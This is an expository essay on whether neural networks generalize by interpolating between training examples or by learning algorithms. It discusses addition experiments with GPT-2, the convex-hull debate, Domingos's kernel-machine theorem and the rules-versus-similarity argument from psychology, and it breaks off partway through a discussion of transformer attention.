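# Interpolation and algorithm learning: are they different explanations of how neural networks generalize?

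## The two explanations and why they may coincide

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts them in small steps so that the network's answers on a collection of examples move closer to the right ones. A network generalizes when it succeeds on cases outside that collection. Researchers usually explain this success by saying either that the examples included cases close enough to the new ones or that the network learned a general procedure.

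In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They trained it on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible additions, and it then answered all of the other 30% correctly.

In a random split, chance decides which sums the network learns from (the training set) and which the experimenters keep back (the test set). A network that had only memorized its 7,000 training sums could not answer the other 3,000, so success on the test set rules out pure memorization. It rules out little else, because nearly every test sum is very close to a training sum. For example, the closest neighbors of 47+38 are 46+38, 48+38, 47+37 and 47+39. Each has a 70% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all four are missing is about 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. An out-of-distribution test avoids this problem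 by using sums from a region or of a kind that the training set lacks, such as a whole block of neighboring sums, or sums of three-digit numbers.

### The two accounts

On the coverage account, a model succeeds on new cases because its training data contained suitably related cases. For 47+38, these might be the four neighbors above, which are close on the number line, but cases can also be related in other ways. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats two fragments of input as interchangeable if they have produced the same results in shared contexts. A new case is covered if swapping interchangeable fragments can turn it into a training case. Coverage in this sense depends only on the dataset, so one can work out which new cases a training set covers before training a model.

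On the algorithmic account, a model succeeds on new cases because it learned a procedure that works for the whole task. For addition, this could be the school method of adding the units, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. The model can then solve 46+38 whether or not that sum was in the training set, as long as the set had enough examples for it to learn the steps.

Hu and colleagues, who call the two kinds of behavior case-based and rule-based reasoning, point out that the school method of addition also needs memory. To work out 42+57 digit by digit, one has to know that 2+7 is 9 and that 4+5 is 9. They call such facts "unit rules", and they count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite number of them that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. If a model can answer 42+57 only after seeing that sum in training, its unit rules are whole cases. So a procedure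 also depends on what the training data covers, but it needs only the single-digit sums, with and without a carry, rather than 10,000 two-digit sums. The dispute is over what the training data has to cover and how far the model can generalize once the data covers it. The coverage explanation doesn't require a literal lookup, since Hu and colleagues say that by case-based reasoning they mean a pattern of behavior, not a program that fetches similar cases from a database.

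### What each account implies about scale

Scaling in machine learning means using more training data, more parameters or longer training. On the coverage account, extra data helps only to the extent that it covers more cases. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found this pattern in vision models, where success on new combinations of familiar concepts depended on the variety of combinations in training rather than the amount of data. On this account, extra parameters should matter less. When Chang and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of an artificial task, the amount of training data that GPT-2 models needed grew at the same rate whether the model had 68 million or 1.5 billion parameters, as one would expect if the data sets the limit.

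On the algorithmic account, a larger or longer-trained model can find a general procedure where a smaller or less-trained one had only a list of answers. The usual argument is that a procedure takes up less room than the list it replaces. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied families of tasks assembled from reusable parts. As each task combines more parts, the number of possible tasks grows rapidly, and so does the capacity needed to memorize them all. Yet they proved that a network can approximate such a family to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of parts. In their experiments, networks generalized to unseen combinations as data and model size grew, provided the training tasks covered the space of tasks well enough. These findings can be cited in support of either account.

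Model size and training time also interact in ways that neither explanation captures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on half of all the division problems in an arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. For several primes, the smallest networks to master the task had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated minimum for storing each training answer separately, which is good evidence that they had learned something more compact than the data. Larger networks memorized faster, and past a certain size they fitted the training set first and got the test problems right only later, a delay known as grokking. Training for longer does not always help, though. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run of 1.5 million training steps in which accuracy on ordinary sums and differences levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on one withheld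 pair of numbers, 5 and 7, stayed at zero.

### Predicting from similarity

To see why the two accounts might collapse into one, it helps to have the simplest similarity-based methods in view. Nearest-neighbor prediction stores every training case, finds the one closest to the new input and copies its answer. Kernel prediction consults all the stored cases at once. It uses a kernel, a function K that scores how similar two inputs are, and lets the more similar cases count for more. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Pooling* gives the standard formula:

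$$\hat{y}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(x,x_j)}$$

Here x is the new input, xᵢ is the i-th of n training inputs and yᵢ is the answer for xᵢ. Dividing by the sum of the scores makes the weights add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average of training answers. A more general version replaces the answers with learned coefficients and adds a constant. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) starts from this version.

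If closeness is measured by the numbers being added, the four nearest neighbors of 47+38 are 46+38, 48+38, 47+37 and 47+39. If all four are in the training set, nearest-neighbor prediction copies one of their answers, 84 or 86, and is wrong either way. A kernel predictor that gives the four equal weight, and everything else almost none, gets the correct answer, 85. But if 99+99 is in the test set, a kernel predictor whose scores are never negative cannot produce 198, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest answer it averages, and no training answer is larger than 197.

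### The worry

Both methods compared inputs using the raw numbers, but a network does not have to. A network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. The vector a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's representation space. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network whose layers rely on an operation called attention. For each position in a text, attention averages information from the positions available to it, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. The kernel formula uses the same arithmetic. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* presents kernel prediction, which matches a new input against the training inputs and averages the training answers, as a forerunner of attention. The resemblance alone does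 not settle whether GPT-2 interpolates between training cases, because attention averages over pieces of the current input rather than over stored training cases.

More importantly, training shapes the representations, and so affects which inputs lie close together. Suppose some layer of the network places every sum at a point that depends only on its total. Then 47+38 lands exactly where 50+35 and 60+25 do. There are 86 ways to make 85 from numbers in this range, and a random split leaves most of them in the training set. The nearest training sum to 47+38 is therefore at distance zero and has the correct answer. The same is true of any other sum whose total appears in the training set.

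Both accounts are true of this network. According to the coverage account, it succeeded because a stored case lay next to the new one in representation space. According to the algorithmic account, the earlier layers must have added 47 and 38, or they could not have put the sum in the right place. Both accounts predict 85, and they make the same prediction for every other sum under the proviso, so no score on those sums favors one over the other. The worry is that they may be two ways of describing the same thing.

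The imagined network is plausible, though tidier than most real ones. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents that late in training, a classifier comes to assign each test example to the class whose average training vector in the last layer is nearest. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) proved an upper bound on the error rate that tightens as inputs of the same class, including unseen ones, cluster together in representation space. They connect the late onset of this clustering with the delay in grokking. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) studied addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock and found that the vectors for the numbers and the weights for the answers lie on matching circles.

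The worry also has a mathematical version. Domingos proved that, in the limit of very small training steps, any model trained by gradient descent predicts with a kernel-style sum over its training examples, although the coefficients in the sum vary with the new input. The kernel compares how the model's output at two inputs responds to changes in its parameters. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to commonly used training methods and stresses that inputs that look very different can be close by this measure. If the theorem makes every such network a similarity-based predictor, that includes a network that adds by the school method.

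An obvious objection is that this explanation attributes to similarity what the procedure achieved. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) ran nearest-neighbor prediction on a task with one case withheld. It was always wrong when it used the raw inputs, but right 72 to 100% of the time when it used the internal vectors of networks that had mastered the task, taken from the final layer for a cell and its two neighbors. Gray concludes that the network's computation had built the representation in which similarity works. Gray grants that one could design such a representation by hand, but argues that "constructing that representation already requires knowing the answer". A person can always make a representation fit the rule by counting two inputs as similar whenever the rule gives them the same answer. The objection has force against that approach, but less against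 a network that learned its representation from the training data without being given the rule. A defender of the coverage account can reply that good coverage is what makes it possible to learn a good similarity measure from examples.

### What depends on telling them apart

Scaling closes only some generalization gaps. It closed the gap in the networks of Redhardt and colleagues, but their paper also cites many reports of gaps that stayed open as models grew. When Hu and colleagues withheld a whole block of neighboring sums, their models failed in the middle of the block, and neither larger models nor a wider range of numbers fixed this. Chang and colleagues found a task structure that GPT-2 could not master in normal training, even when the training set contained nearly every combination. Scaling the model up to 1.5 billion parameters brought no significant improvement.

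It would matter in practice whether a gap closed because the data filled in or because the network found a procedure. If missing coverage keeps a gap open, the remedy is to collect the missing kinds of example. If the network has failed to find a procedure that its data already supports, more of the same data may not help, and it would make sense to try a larger model, longer training or a different training method. But if the two explanations always predict the same behavior, there is no answer to which one explains the difference, and no reason for either remedy.

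*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the dispute over whether deep learning systems extrapolate or merely interpolate (predict new cases from their closeness to training cases) as a proxy for the dispute over whether they understand anything. If a network can interpolate in a space where interpolating amounts to adding, both sides may be right about it. But if defenders of the coverage account can choose the representation space after seeing the network succeed, they can fit their account to nearly any success without having predicted it.

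## What "interpolation" means, and in which space

People who say that a network "only interpolates" can mean at least four things:

- Exact fit: the network gives the right answer on every training example. Mikhail Belkin and other learning theorists use the word this way, and speak of an "interpolation regime" when a network's error on its training data reaches zero.
- Hull membership: the new case lies inside the region that the training cases enclose, which mathematicians call their convex hull.
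- Closeness: the new case lies near training cases by some stated measure of distance.
- Weighted similarity: the network's output on the new case is a sum over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the new case.

The coverage account depends on interpolation meaning something like closeness. Arguments for and against the account often rely on one of the other meanings, but a model can interpolate in one sense and not in another.

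Exact fit concerns only the training data, so memorization is enough to achieve it. Yousefzadeh (2021) recalls in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that networks can reach perfect accuracy on training images with random labels, where there is no rule to learn.

To picture a convex hull, plot each addition problem as a point on a flat grid, with the first number across and the second number up, and put a nail at every training sum. A rubber band stretched around all the nails encloses the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates the idea with a similar polygon, and expects a model to interpolate at points inside it and extrapolate at points outside. In symbols, a point x is in the hull of the training points xᵢ if

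$$x=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

For example, 47+38 is in the hull if 46+38 and 48+38 are both training sums, because it is their midpoint.

A point can be inside the hull but far from every training point, or outside it but close to one. If experimenters withhold a block of sums from the middle of the grid, the block is inside the hull, but its center is far from any training point. Hu and colleagues' models failed at the center of such a block. If 99+99 is the only sum missing from the training set, it is outside the hull because it is a corner of the grid, yet it is only one step from 98+99.

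### The convex-hull dispute

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a few thousand random points covers nearly all of the region they are drawn from. This stops being true as the number of dimensions grows. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, including directions not aligned with an axis, and with more dimensions there are many more directions where this can happen.

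In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as a new sample lying inside the convex hull of the training set. They explicitly exclude the other sense of the word, fitting the training data exactly. They argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull. To keep them inside, the training set would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d, to on the order of 2ᵈ examples, or about 10³⁰ when d = 100.

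Whether new points are likely to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, so a curve that bends through 50 dimensions counts as 50-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on artificial data. When they drew points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a space of many dimensions, new points on the curve still fell outside the hull unless the training set was exponentially large. When they instead placed four-dimensional data flat inside a larger space, the extra dimensions made no difference. Images have thousands of pixels but may vary in only a few ways, and that alone would not keep new images inside the hull.

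They then turned to three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs). To see whether a learned representation would help, they took the 512-number vectors that an image network called ResNet18, trained on ImageNet, produces for each image. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers, chosen at random, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

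| Test images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping more numbers can move a point out of the hull but never into it, so the share of points inside cannot be higher with all 512 numbers than with 30. Only the ImageNet row uses a network trained on the dataset it was tested on. Yousefzadeh tested a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, and found that all the test images lay outside the hull, both in pixel space and in the network's 64-dimensional layer shortly before the final classification.

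If interpolation meant being inside the hull, these results would refute the claim that image networks only interpolate. Balestriero and colleagues argue more cautiously that working outside the hull is no sign of poor generalization, since the networks classify test images very well there.

The results also don't show how far outside the hull the images are. In pixel space, Yousefzadeh found that the most distant CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. The hull is about 13,600 units across, and two training images are about 4,800 units apart on average. Yousefzadeh calls this extrapolation moderate but not negligible, because moving an image into the hull changed the object it depicted.

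A measure that puts every test image on the same side cannot explain why a network gets some of them right and others wrong. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* similarly argues that when a dataset has more dimensions than examples, a new point will almost never be in its hull, so computing the hull is "ultimately useless".

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry but disputes the choice of space. For example, two units in a network might each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. As the input moves along the line, the two activity levels trace a curve. A test input between two training inputs on the line is in their hull, but in the plane of activity levels it falls outside the hull, because the curve bends away from the straight segment that joins the two training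 points. A simple case of interpolation can therefore look like extrapolation in the space of activity levels.

To look for a simpler space of this kind in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress the 128 activity levels into a narrow middle layer and reconstruct them from it. If the original classifier is just as accurate when it receives the reconstructions, the narrow layer has kept the information the classifier uses. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve accuracy. Almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images when the narrow layer had two, four or eight numbers, and about half did when it had 16. Most test images remain outside the hull in the 128-unit layer itself, so the reply does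 not contradict the measurements of Balestriero and colleagues.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) had dismissed the idea that test images might fall inside the hull in some "imaginary feature space", because they stay outside it even in the features that trained models extract. The autoencoder shows that such a space can exist, but the result depends heavily on the layer width the analyst chooses. Narrow layers of 8 and 16 numbers both preserve the classifier's accuracy, yet one puts nearly all the test images inside the hull and the other only half. Nothing in the network determines which space is the right one.

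In the 16-number space, plenty of test images fell on each side of the hull's boundary, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance was the better predictor, while the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. An image outside the hull but near a training image was likely to get the right label, and one inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to get a wrong one. The pattern held for several measures of distance, with some exceptions among the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway. Distances in the 128-unit layer also separated right from wrong answers more sharply in the more accurate networks.

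This is good evidence that accuracy correlates with closeness, but weaker evidence that closeness explains accuracy, because the network itself produced the space in which the distances are measured. If the earlier layers handle an ambiguous digit badly, its vector is likely to land between the clusters of 4s and 9s, where there are few training vectors. Distance and error would then rise together whether those layers compare images with stored examples or apply a general procedure. Distances in pixel space would not have this problem, because the network does not affect them.

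### Domingos's theorem

Weighted similarity seems to avoid the choice of space altogether, because Domingos derives the similarity measure from training itself. Write f(x; w) for the network's output on input x when its parameters are w. The gradient of f at x, written ∇f(x), is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives how much the output on x would change if that parameter increased slightly. To compare two inputs at a given moment in training, take the dot product of their gradients, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. This number is called the tangent kernel, K_t(x, x′). It is large when a parameter change that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel over the whole of training, from time 0 to time T:

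$$K_{\text{path}}(x,x')=\int_0^T K_t(x,x')\,dt,\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla f(x;w(t))\cdot\nabla f(x';w(t)).$$

The derivation takes three steps. Training reduces a loss, which is a sum of the errors ℓᵢ on the individual training examples. When the training steps are very small, the parameters move smoothly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. By the chain rule of calculus, the output on any input x then changes at the rate

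$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),$$

where ℓᵢ′(t) is how quickly the error on example i grows as the output on that example increases. In other words, each training example pushes the parameters so as to correct its own error, and the push spills over to x in proportion to the tangent kernel.

The second step is to add up these changes over training, which gives the final output:

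$$f(x;w(T))=f(x;w(0))-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Finally, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, so that the formula takes the shape of a kernel machine, the general kind of kernel predictor with learned coefficients and an added constant:

$$f(x;w(T))=\sum_i a_i(x)\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i)+b(x).$$

Here b(x) is the output before training, and aᵢ(x) is minus the average of ℓᵢ′ over training, with more weight on the moments when x and xᵢ were more similar.

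Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorize their training data and match new inputs against it. This would explain why their performance can drop quickly as inputs get further from the training examples. Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations.

A very small model shows that being a kernel machine doesn't force a model to fail far from its data. Let f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, with both parameters starting at zero, and train it on just two sums, 1+0 = 1 and 0+1 = 1. Both parameters converge to 1. The gradient of this model at (a, b) is (a, b) itself, so the similarity between two inputs is simply their dot product. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that for linear models like this one the formula is exact even when the training steps are not small. Written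 as a sum over the training examples, each of which ends up with a total weight of 1, the prediction for 5,000+7,000 is

$$1\times(5000\cdot 1+7000\cdot 0)+1\times(5000\cdot 0+7000\cdot 1)=12000.$$

The answer is right, even though the new sum is thousands of units from both training sums and far outside their hull, the short segment between them. The model is a kernel machine that also adds. The limit on weighted averages doesn't apply, because a general kernel machine's weights don't have to sum to 1 and its similarity scores can grow without bound.

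Courtois and colleagues ran experiments to see what the theorem implies for trained networks. In one task the input had 64 positions, two of them marked, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. Copying the answer of the nearest training input doesn't work, because inputs at the same distance can have different answers. After training on about 1,000 examples, the network answered all 2,016 possible inputs correctly.

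A harder task was to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple procedure solves this by going along each row and tracking whether the number of outline pixels so far is odd or even. An image network called a U-Net, trained on 10,000 shapes, produced filled shapes that overlapped the correct ones by 99.8%. On a shape more complicated than any in training, the overlap was 51%.

Courtois and colleagues also built a network whose structure let it carry out the odd-or-even procedure on single rows. They trained it on rows with 10 marked positions, and its error on rows with 20 was about one in ten million. When they inserted extra layers, the error on rows with 20 rose to about one in a hundred, ten times the error on rows with 10.

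They read the failures as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known data. But the two-mark network, which got every possible input right, was trained by the plain gradient descent that the 2020 theorem describes, while the U-Net was trained by a more elaborate method that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem applies to every network trained by gradient descent, so it cannot explain why one found the rule and another did not.

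### Two objections and the exact versions

One objection is that an ordinary kernel machine's weights are fixed once training ends, but here aᵢ(x) and b(x) vary with the new input. Domingos acknowledges this but replies that the weights play a similar role, since they give more weight to examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) objects that the result can be "much more complex than a typical kernel machine".

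The objection matters because a kernel formula whose weights vary freely with the input can represent any function. For any function g and any kernel K that is never zero, giving the first training example the weight g(x)/K(x, x₁) and all the others zero reproduces g exactly. Domingos's weights are not free in this way, since the course of training determines them, but the theorem's content then comes entirely from the details of training rather than the form of the final formula. Courtois and colleagues, who find the varying weights "difficult to interpret", prefer to stop one step earlier in the derivation, where the change in the network's output at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine with weights that don't depend on x.

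Domingos's version also assumes infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues later proved a version for finite steps, with an error that shrinks with the step size. Guo and colleagues extended the result to common training methods, but their version describes the average output over many possible training runs and assumes smoother networks than many in common use.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed the error. It proved that if a network gives the same output for every input before training, its final output is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, these combine into a single kernel machine whose weights depend only on the training labels. This works only if the last operation, which turns scores into log-probabilities,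 counts as part of the network rather than the loss. The derivation fails with squared error because the weights change as the prediction errors shrink.

Bell and colleagues checked the result on a small network that sorted 100-dimensional points into three classes. The kernel machine matched the network's outputs to within rounding error. For a network trained on MNIST, they had to compute the gradients at 200 points within each training step to get an accurate match. Earlier approximations used a single point per step, which was not accurate enough.

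So for a large and important class of networks, the weights no longer have to depend on the new input. But Bell and colleagues observe that this moves nearly everything the network has learned into the kernel. In their three-class example, the kernel scores did not follow ordinary distance between points, and the network's predictions stayed confident far from the training data. They interpret this to mean that a network mostly learns a transformation of its input space and then does a trivial calculation on the result. This interpretation is close to the view of deep learning that Domingos wanted to replace.

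The other objection is that training produces the kernel. Guo and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes. The 100 nearest by the tangent kernel became more uniform during training, and by the end most of them had the same label as the chosen point. The network does label a point by its resemblance to training points with that label, but training on the labels created that resemblance. The network's design fixes the formula for the gradients, but their values depend on the parameters, which training changes. Domingos's description of the gradients as predefined features, from which gradient descent merely selects, is therefore true only of their formula.

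In the limit of infinitely wide networks, training does not change the tangent kernel. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* shows that, in this limit, a network trained with a suitable loss is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classic kernel method. The similarity measure is then fixed before training on any labels, so "it only compares new inputs with stored ones" is a substantive claim. In real networks, however, training does change the kernel. Guo and colleagues note that the best finite networks outperform fixed kernels by a wide margin, which suggests that much of their success comes from the similarity measure they learn.

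### What makes the claim testable

The claim that a model only interpolates can't be tested until someone specifies a space and a measure of similarity. Suppose experimenters withhold a block of sums around 50+50 from training. If two sums count as similar when both numbers being added are close, a model that only interpolates should fail at 50+50, because the training set has no sums nearby. If they count as similar when their totals are close, the model should succeed, because the training set includes 1+99, which has the same total.

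Fixing the measure before training is the strictest way to prevent choosing the space after seeing the result. Distance on the number grid, distance between pixels, and Chang and colleagues' rule about interchangeable fragments can all be fixed in advance. A prediction from such a measure can be wrong, and if it is, that form of the coverage account is wrong too.

One can also use a measure that the network has learned, as long as one freezes it before looking at the test answers. For example, Guo and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units on the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit switches on only when the input passes a threshold. When one unit's threshold started at 2, no training input activated that unit, so training never adjusted it, and it first switched on at test inputs above 2. One can detect this from the gradients, without knowing any test answers,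 because no combination of the training inputs' gradients can produce the gradients at those test inputs. The test error stayed higher in this network than in one whose thresholds all lay within the training range.

A frozen measure of this kind can predict where a network will fail, but it explains less about why the network succeeds elsewhere, because the network's own computation produced the measure.

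## The argument that any rule can be redescribed as similarity

If defenders of the coverage account may choose any measure of similarity, they can build one from the rule itself, for example by counting sums as similar when their totals match. Psychologists faced this problem in a long dispute over whether people classify things by applying rules or by comparing them with remembered cases. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) describe and try to answer the argument that the two explanations are not distinct, which they call the mimicry argument.

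### The mimicry argument

One half of the argument turns rules into similarity. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A rule R gives one answer, R(x), for each input x.
2. For any such rule, one can define a dissimilarity score D for pairs of inputs:

$$D(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R(x)=R(y)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. Suppose a memory holds some inputs together with the answers that R gives them. To answer a new input x, find a stored input y with D(x, y) = 0 and copy its answer.
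4. D(x, y) is 0 only when R(x) = R(y), so the copied answer is the one that R gives for x.
5. Comparison with stored cases therefore produces the same answers as the rule, whatever the rule is.

Let R be addition, and let the memory hold 1+4 = 5, 2+2 = 4 and 3+3 = 6. The new problem is 2+3. By ordinary distance on the number grid, its nearest neighbors are 2+2 and 3+3, each one step away, but their answers are wrong for 2+3. By D, its only neighbor is 1+4, and copying that answer gives 5.

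Step 3 assumes the memory holds at least one case with the right answer. It holds none for 4+4, because no stored sum equals 8. A rule with two answers, such as "odd" and "even", needs only two stored cases. But addition of whole numbers of any size has infinitely many answers, so no finite memory is enough. A kernel formula whose weights vary freely with the new input would avoid this problem, but only because the weights would then contain the whole rule.

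The other half of the argument is that similarity can be redescribed as a rule, an idea Hahn and Chater credit to the psychologist Robert Nosofsky and colleagues. A similarity measure is a definite calculation, so one can write out the instructions for it, and those instructions are a rule. With the same three stored sums, the rule could be: "For each stored sum, add the gap between the first numbers to the gap between the second numbers. Copy the answer of the stored sum with the smallest total gap. If there is a tie, use the one listed first." For 2+3, this gives 4, which is wrong, but the system has still followed a rule.

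If both halves of the argument are right, the question of whether people use rules or similarity is empty, and so is the same question about neural networks.

### What counts as similarity, and what counts as a rule

Hahn and Chater admit that ordinary intuitions about similarity are vague, but they find three conditions in them. Similarity depends on the properties two things share, comes in degrees, and is greatest when they are identical. D fits all three poorly. It depends on a single property, the total, and has only two values. It also treats 1+4 as being as close to 2+3 as 2+3 is to itself.

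This excludes D, but a small change produces a measure that passes. Take sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and let d(x, y) be the number of steps between two sums on the grid, which is never more than 198. Now define

$$D^*(x,y)=D(x,y)+\frac{d(x,y)}{199}.$$

D* takes many values, depends on both numbers as well as their total, and is 0 only for identical sums. But it is always below 1 for stored sums with the right total and above 1 for all others. For example, the distance from 2+3 is about 0.01 to 1+4 and about 1.005 to 2+2. Copying the nearest stored answer under D* therefore gives the correct total wherever it did under D.

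D* is also closer than D to what a network might learn. If a late layer grouped sums with the same total into tight clusters but kept a little information about the two numbers being added, distances in that layer would follow roughly the same pattern as D*. So the three conditions on similarity cannot block the mimicry argument by themselves.

The stronger part of the reply is Hahn and Chater's condition that a process is similarity-based only if the system compares a representation of the new item with stored representations. Without this condition, one could always say that a system treats certain items alike because they are similar, and cite that treatment as evidence that they are similar. Hahn and Chater object that similarity measures chosen after the fact in this way "have no explanatory value". They point out that similar rocks make similar splashes, though the water does not compare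 the rocks.

Hahn and Chater also require that rule-based behavior come from following a rule, not merely fit one. In their view, a motorist who stops at a red light follows a rule, because the motorist stops partly out of knowledge of the traffic regulations. The planets' orbits are merely rule-describable, because Newton's laws describe them but the planets have no knowledge of those laws. Any regular behavior is rule-describable, so if that were enough, all regular behavior would be rule-based.

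If a system does compare a new item with something stored, they distinguish rules from similarity by how the comparison works. Suppose the new item is large, brown and furry, barks and has teeth. The system might store the rule "if something barks and is furry, it is a dog". The item must meet this condition completely, but the condition leaves out most of the item's details. Alternatively, the system might store descriptions of animals it has met, each as detailed as the description of the new item, and find the closest one. This match can be better or worse and need not be perfect.

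The comparison can thus be strict or partial, and the stored item can be more abstract than the new one or equally specific. This gives four combinations:

| | Stored item is equally specific | Stored item is more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict match** | A memory bank, which recognizes only old cases | Rules |
| **Partial match** | Similarity to stored cases | Some prototype theories, in which an item needs most of a category's typical features |

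Whether a system is applying a rule or using similarity depends on how abstract the stored item is relative to the new one, and on how the system uses it. Hahn and Chater give the example of someone who knows that monkeys like bananas. This person can apply the knowledge as a rule to conclude that a particular monkey likes bananas, or reason from the similarity between gorillas and monkeys that a gorilla might like them too. The same stored fact can serve either process, so finding an abstract representation in a system does not show that the system uses rules.

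Their framework also provides an answer to the half of the argument that redescribes similarity as rules. It is an empirical question whether a system stores a statement of its similarity measure or simply has the measure built into its workings. If it stores a statement, it applies a rule whenever it makes a comparison. But that rule is so general that calling the system rule-based for this reason doesn't explain what it compares a new item with.

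### Networks that match nothing

In the 1990s, some researchers described neural networks as relying on similarity, and others as using implicit rules that the right analysis could extract. Hahn and Chater reject both descriptions for standard networks trained by back-propagation, the usual way to calculate the gradients in gradient descent. Such a network does not store its past inputs, so it cannot compare a new input with them. It does store weights (the parameters that set the strength of its connections), but it does not match them against the input. Its activity is a complicated function of both. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but this involves no comparison between them, just as similar rocks produce similar splashes without being compared.

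By this standard, Domingos's theorem shows only that a network's behavior can be described in terms of similarity. A trained network does not store a list of its training examples or compute their gradients when it answers 47+38. The path kernel is part of a mathematical account of how training produced the weights. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that the network itself compares new inputs with training examples. This does not refute the coverage account, which Hu and colleagues explicitly frame as a claim about patterns of behavior.

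The standard is just as strict about rules. Hahn and Chater deny that a system follows a rule if the rule is merely built into its workings. Their example is modus ponens, the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". A program made of if-then instructions that act whenever their conditions hold carries out modus ponens all the time. But none of the instructions states modus ponens, so Hahn and Chater conclude that the program does not follow it as a rule. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator does not follow the rules of addition, because its circuits carry out the steps but contain no statement of the rules.

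A calculator nevertheless has a procedure that works for every sum within its range, and the algorithmic account requires only that of a network. So although Hahn and Chater can distinguish rules from similarity in systems that match representations, the dispute over how networks generalize is partly about systems that may not do any matching.

### Whether attention changes the verdict

Hahn and Chater were writing about a kind of network that predates transformers. In a transformer, each position in the text produces a query vector and a key vector. Attention compares the query q from one position with the key kⱼ from each position j available to it, and gives that position the weight

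$$w_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}}},$$

where m is the number of entries in a key. It then uses these weights to average a further set of vectors, called values. This is a comparison between representations, and it comes in degrees, so it seems to be just what Hahn and Chater found missing.

However, the keys come from the current text, not from stored training cases, so attention is no evidence that GPT-2 compares 47+38 with the sums it was trained on. If the text includes solved examples before the new problem, the keys can represent whole cases and the network can compare the new problem with them, but these cases are in the current text rather than recalled from training.

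It is also doubtful that attention measures similarity. Hahn and Chater say in a footnote that the dot product of an input and a set of weights measures similarity only if the input vectors have a standard length. The same problem can arise with keys, so a key identical to the query doesn't always get the highest score. For example, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with an identical key, but 3 with the key (3, 3), which is much further away.

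Giving all the vectors the same length would solve that problem but not a deeper one. Transformers compute queries and keys with separate sets of learned weights, so the key that best matches a query need not come from a position that resembles the query's own. When a transformer adds two numbers, for example, it would be useful for the units digit of one to attend to the units digit of the other, whatever the two digits are. In 47 + 38, the 7 would attend to the 8 because of the 8's place in the problem.

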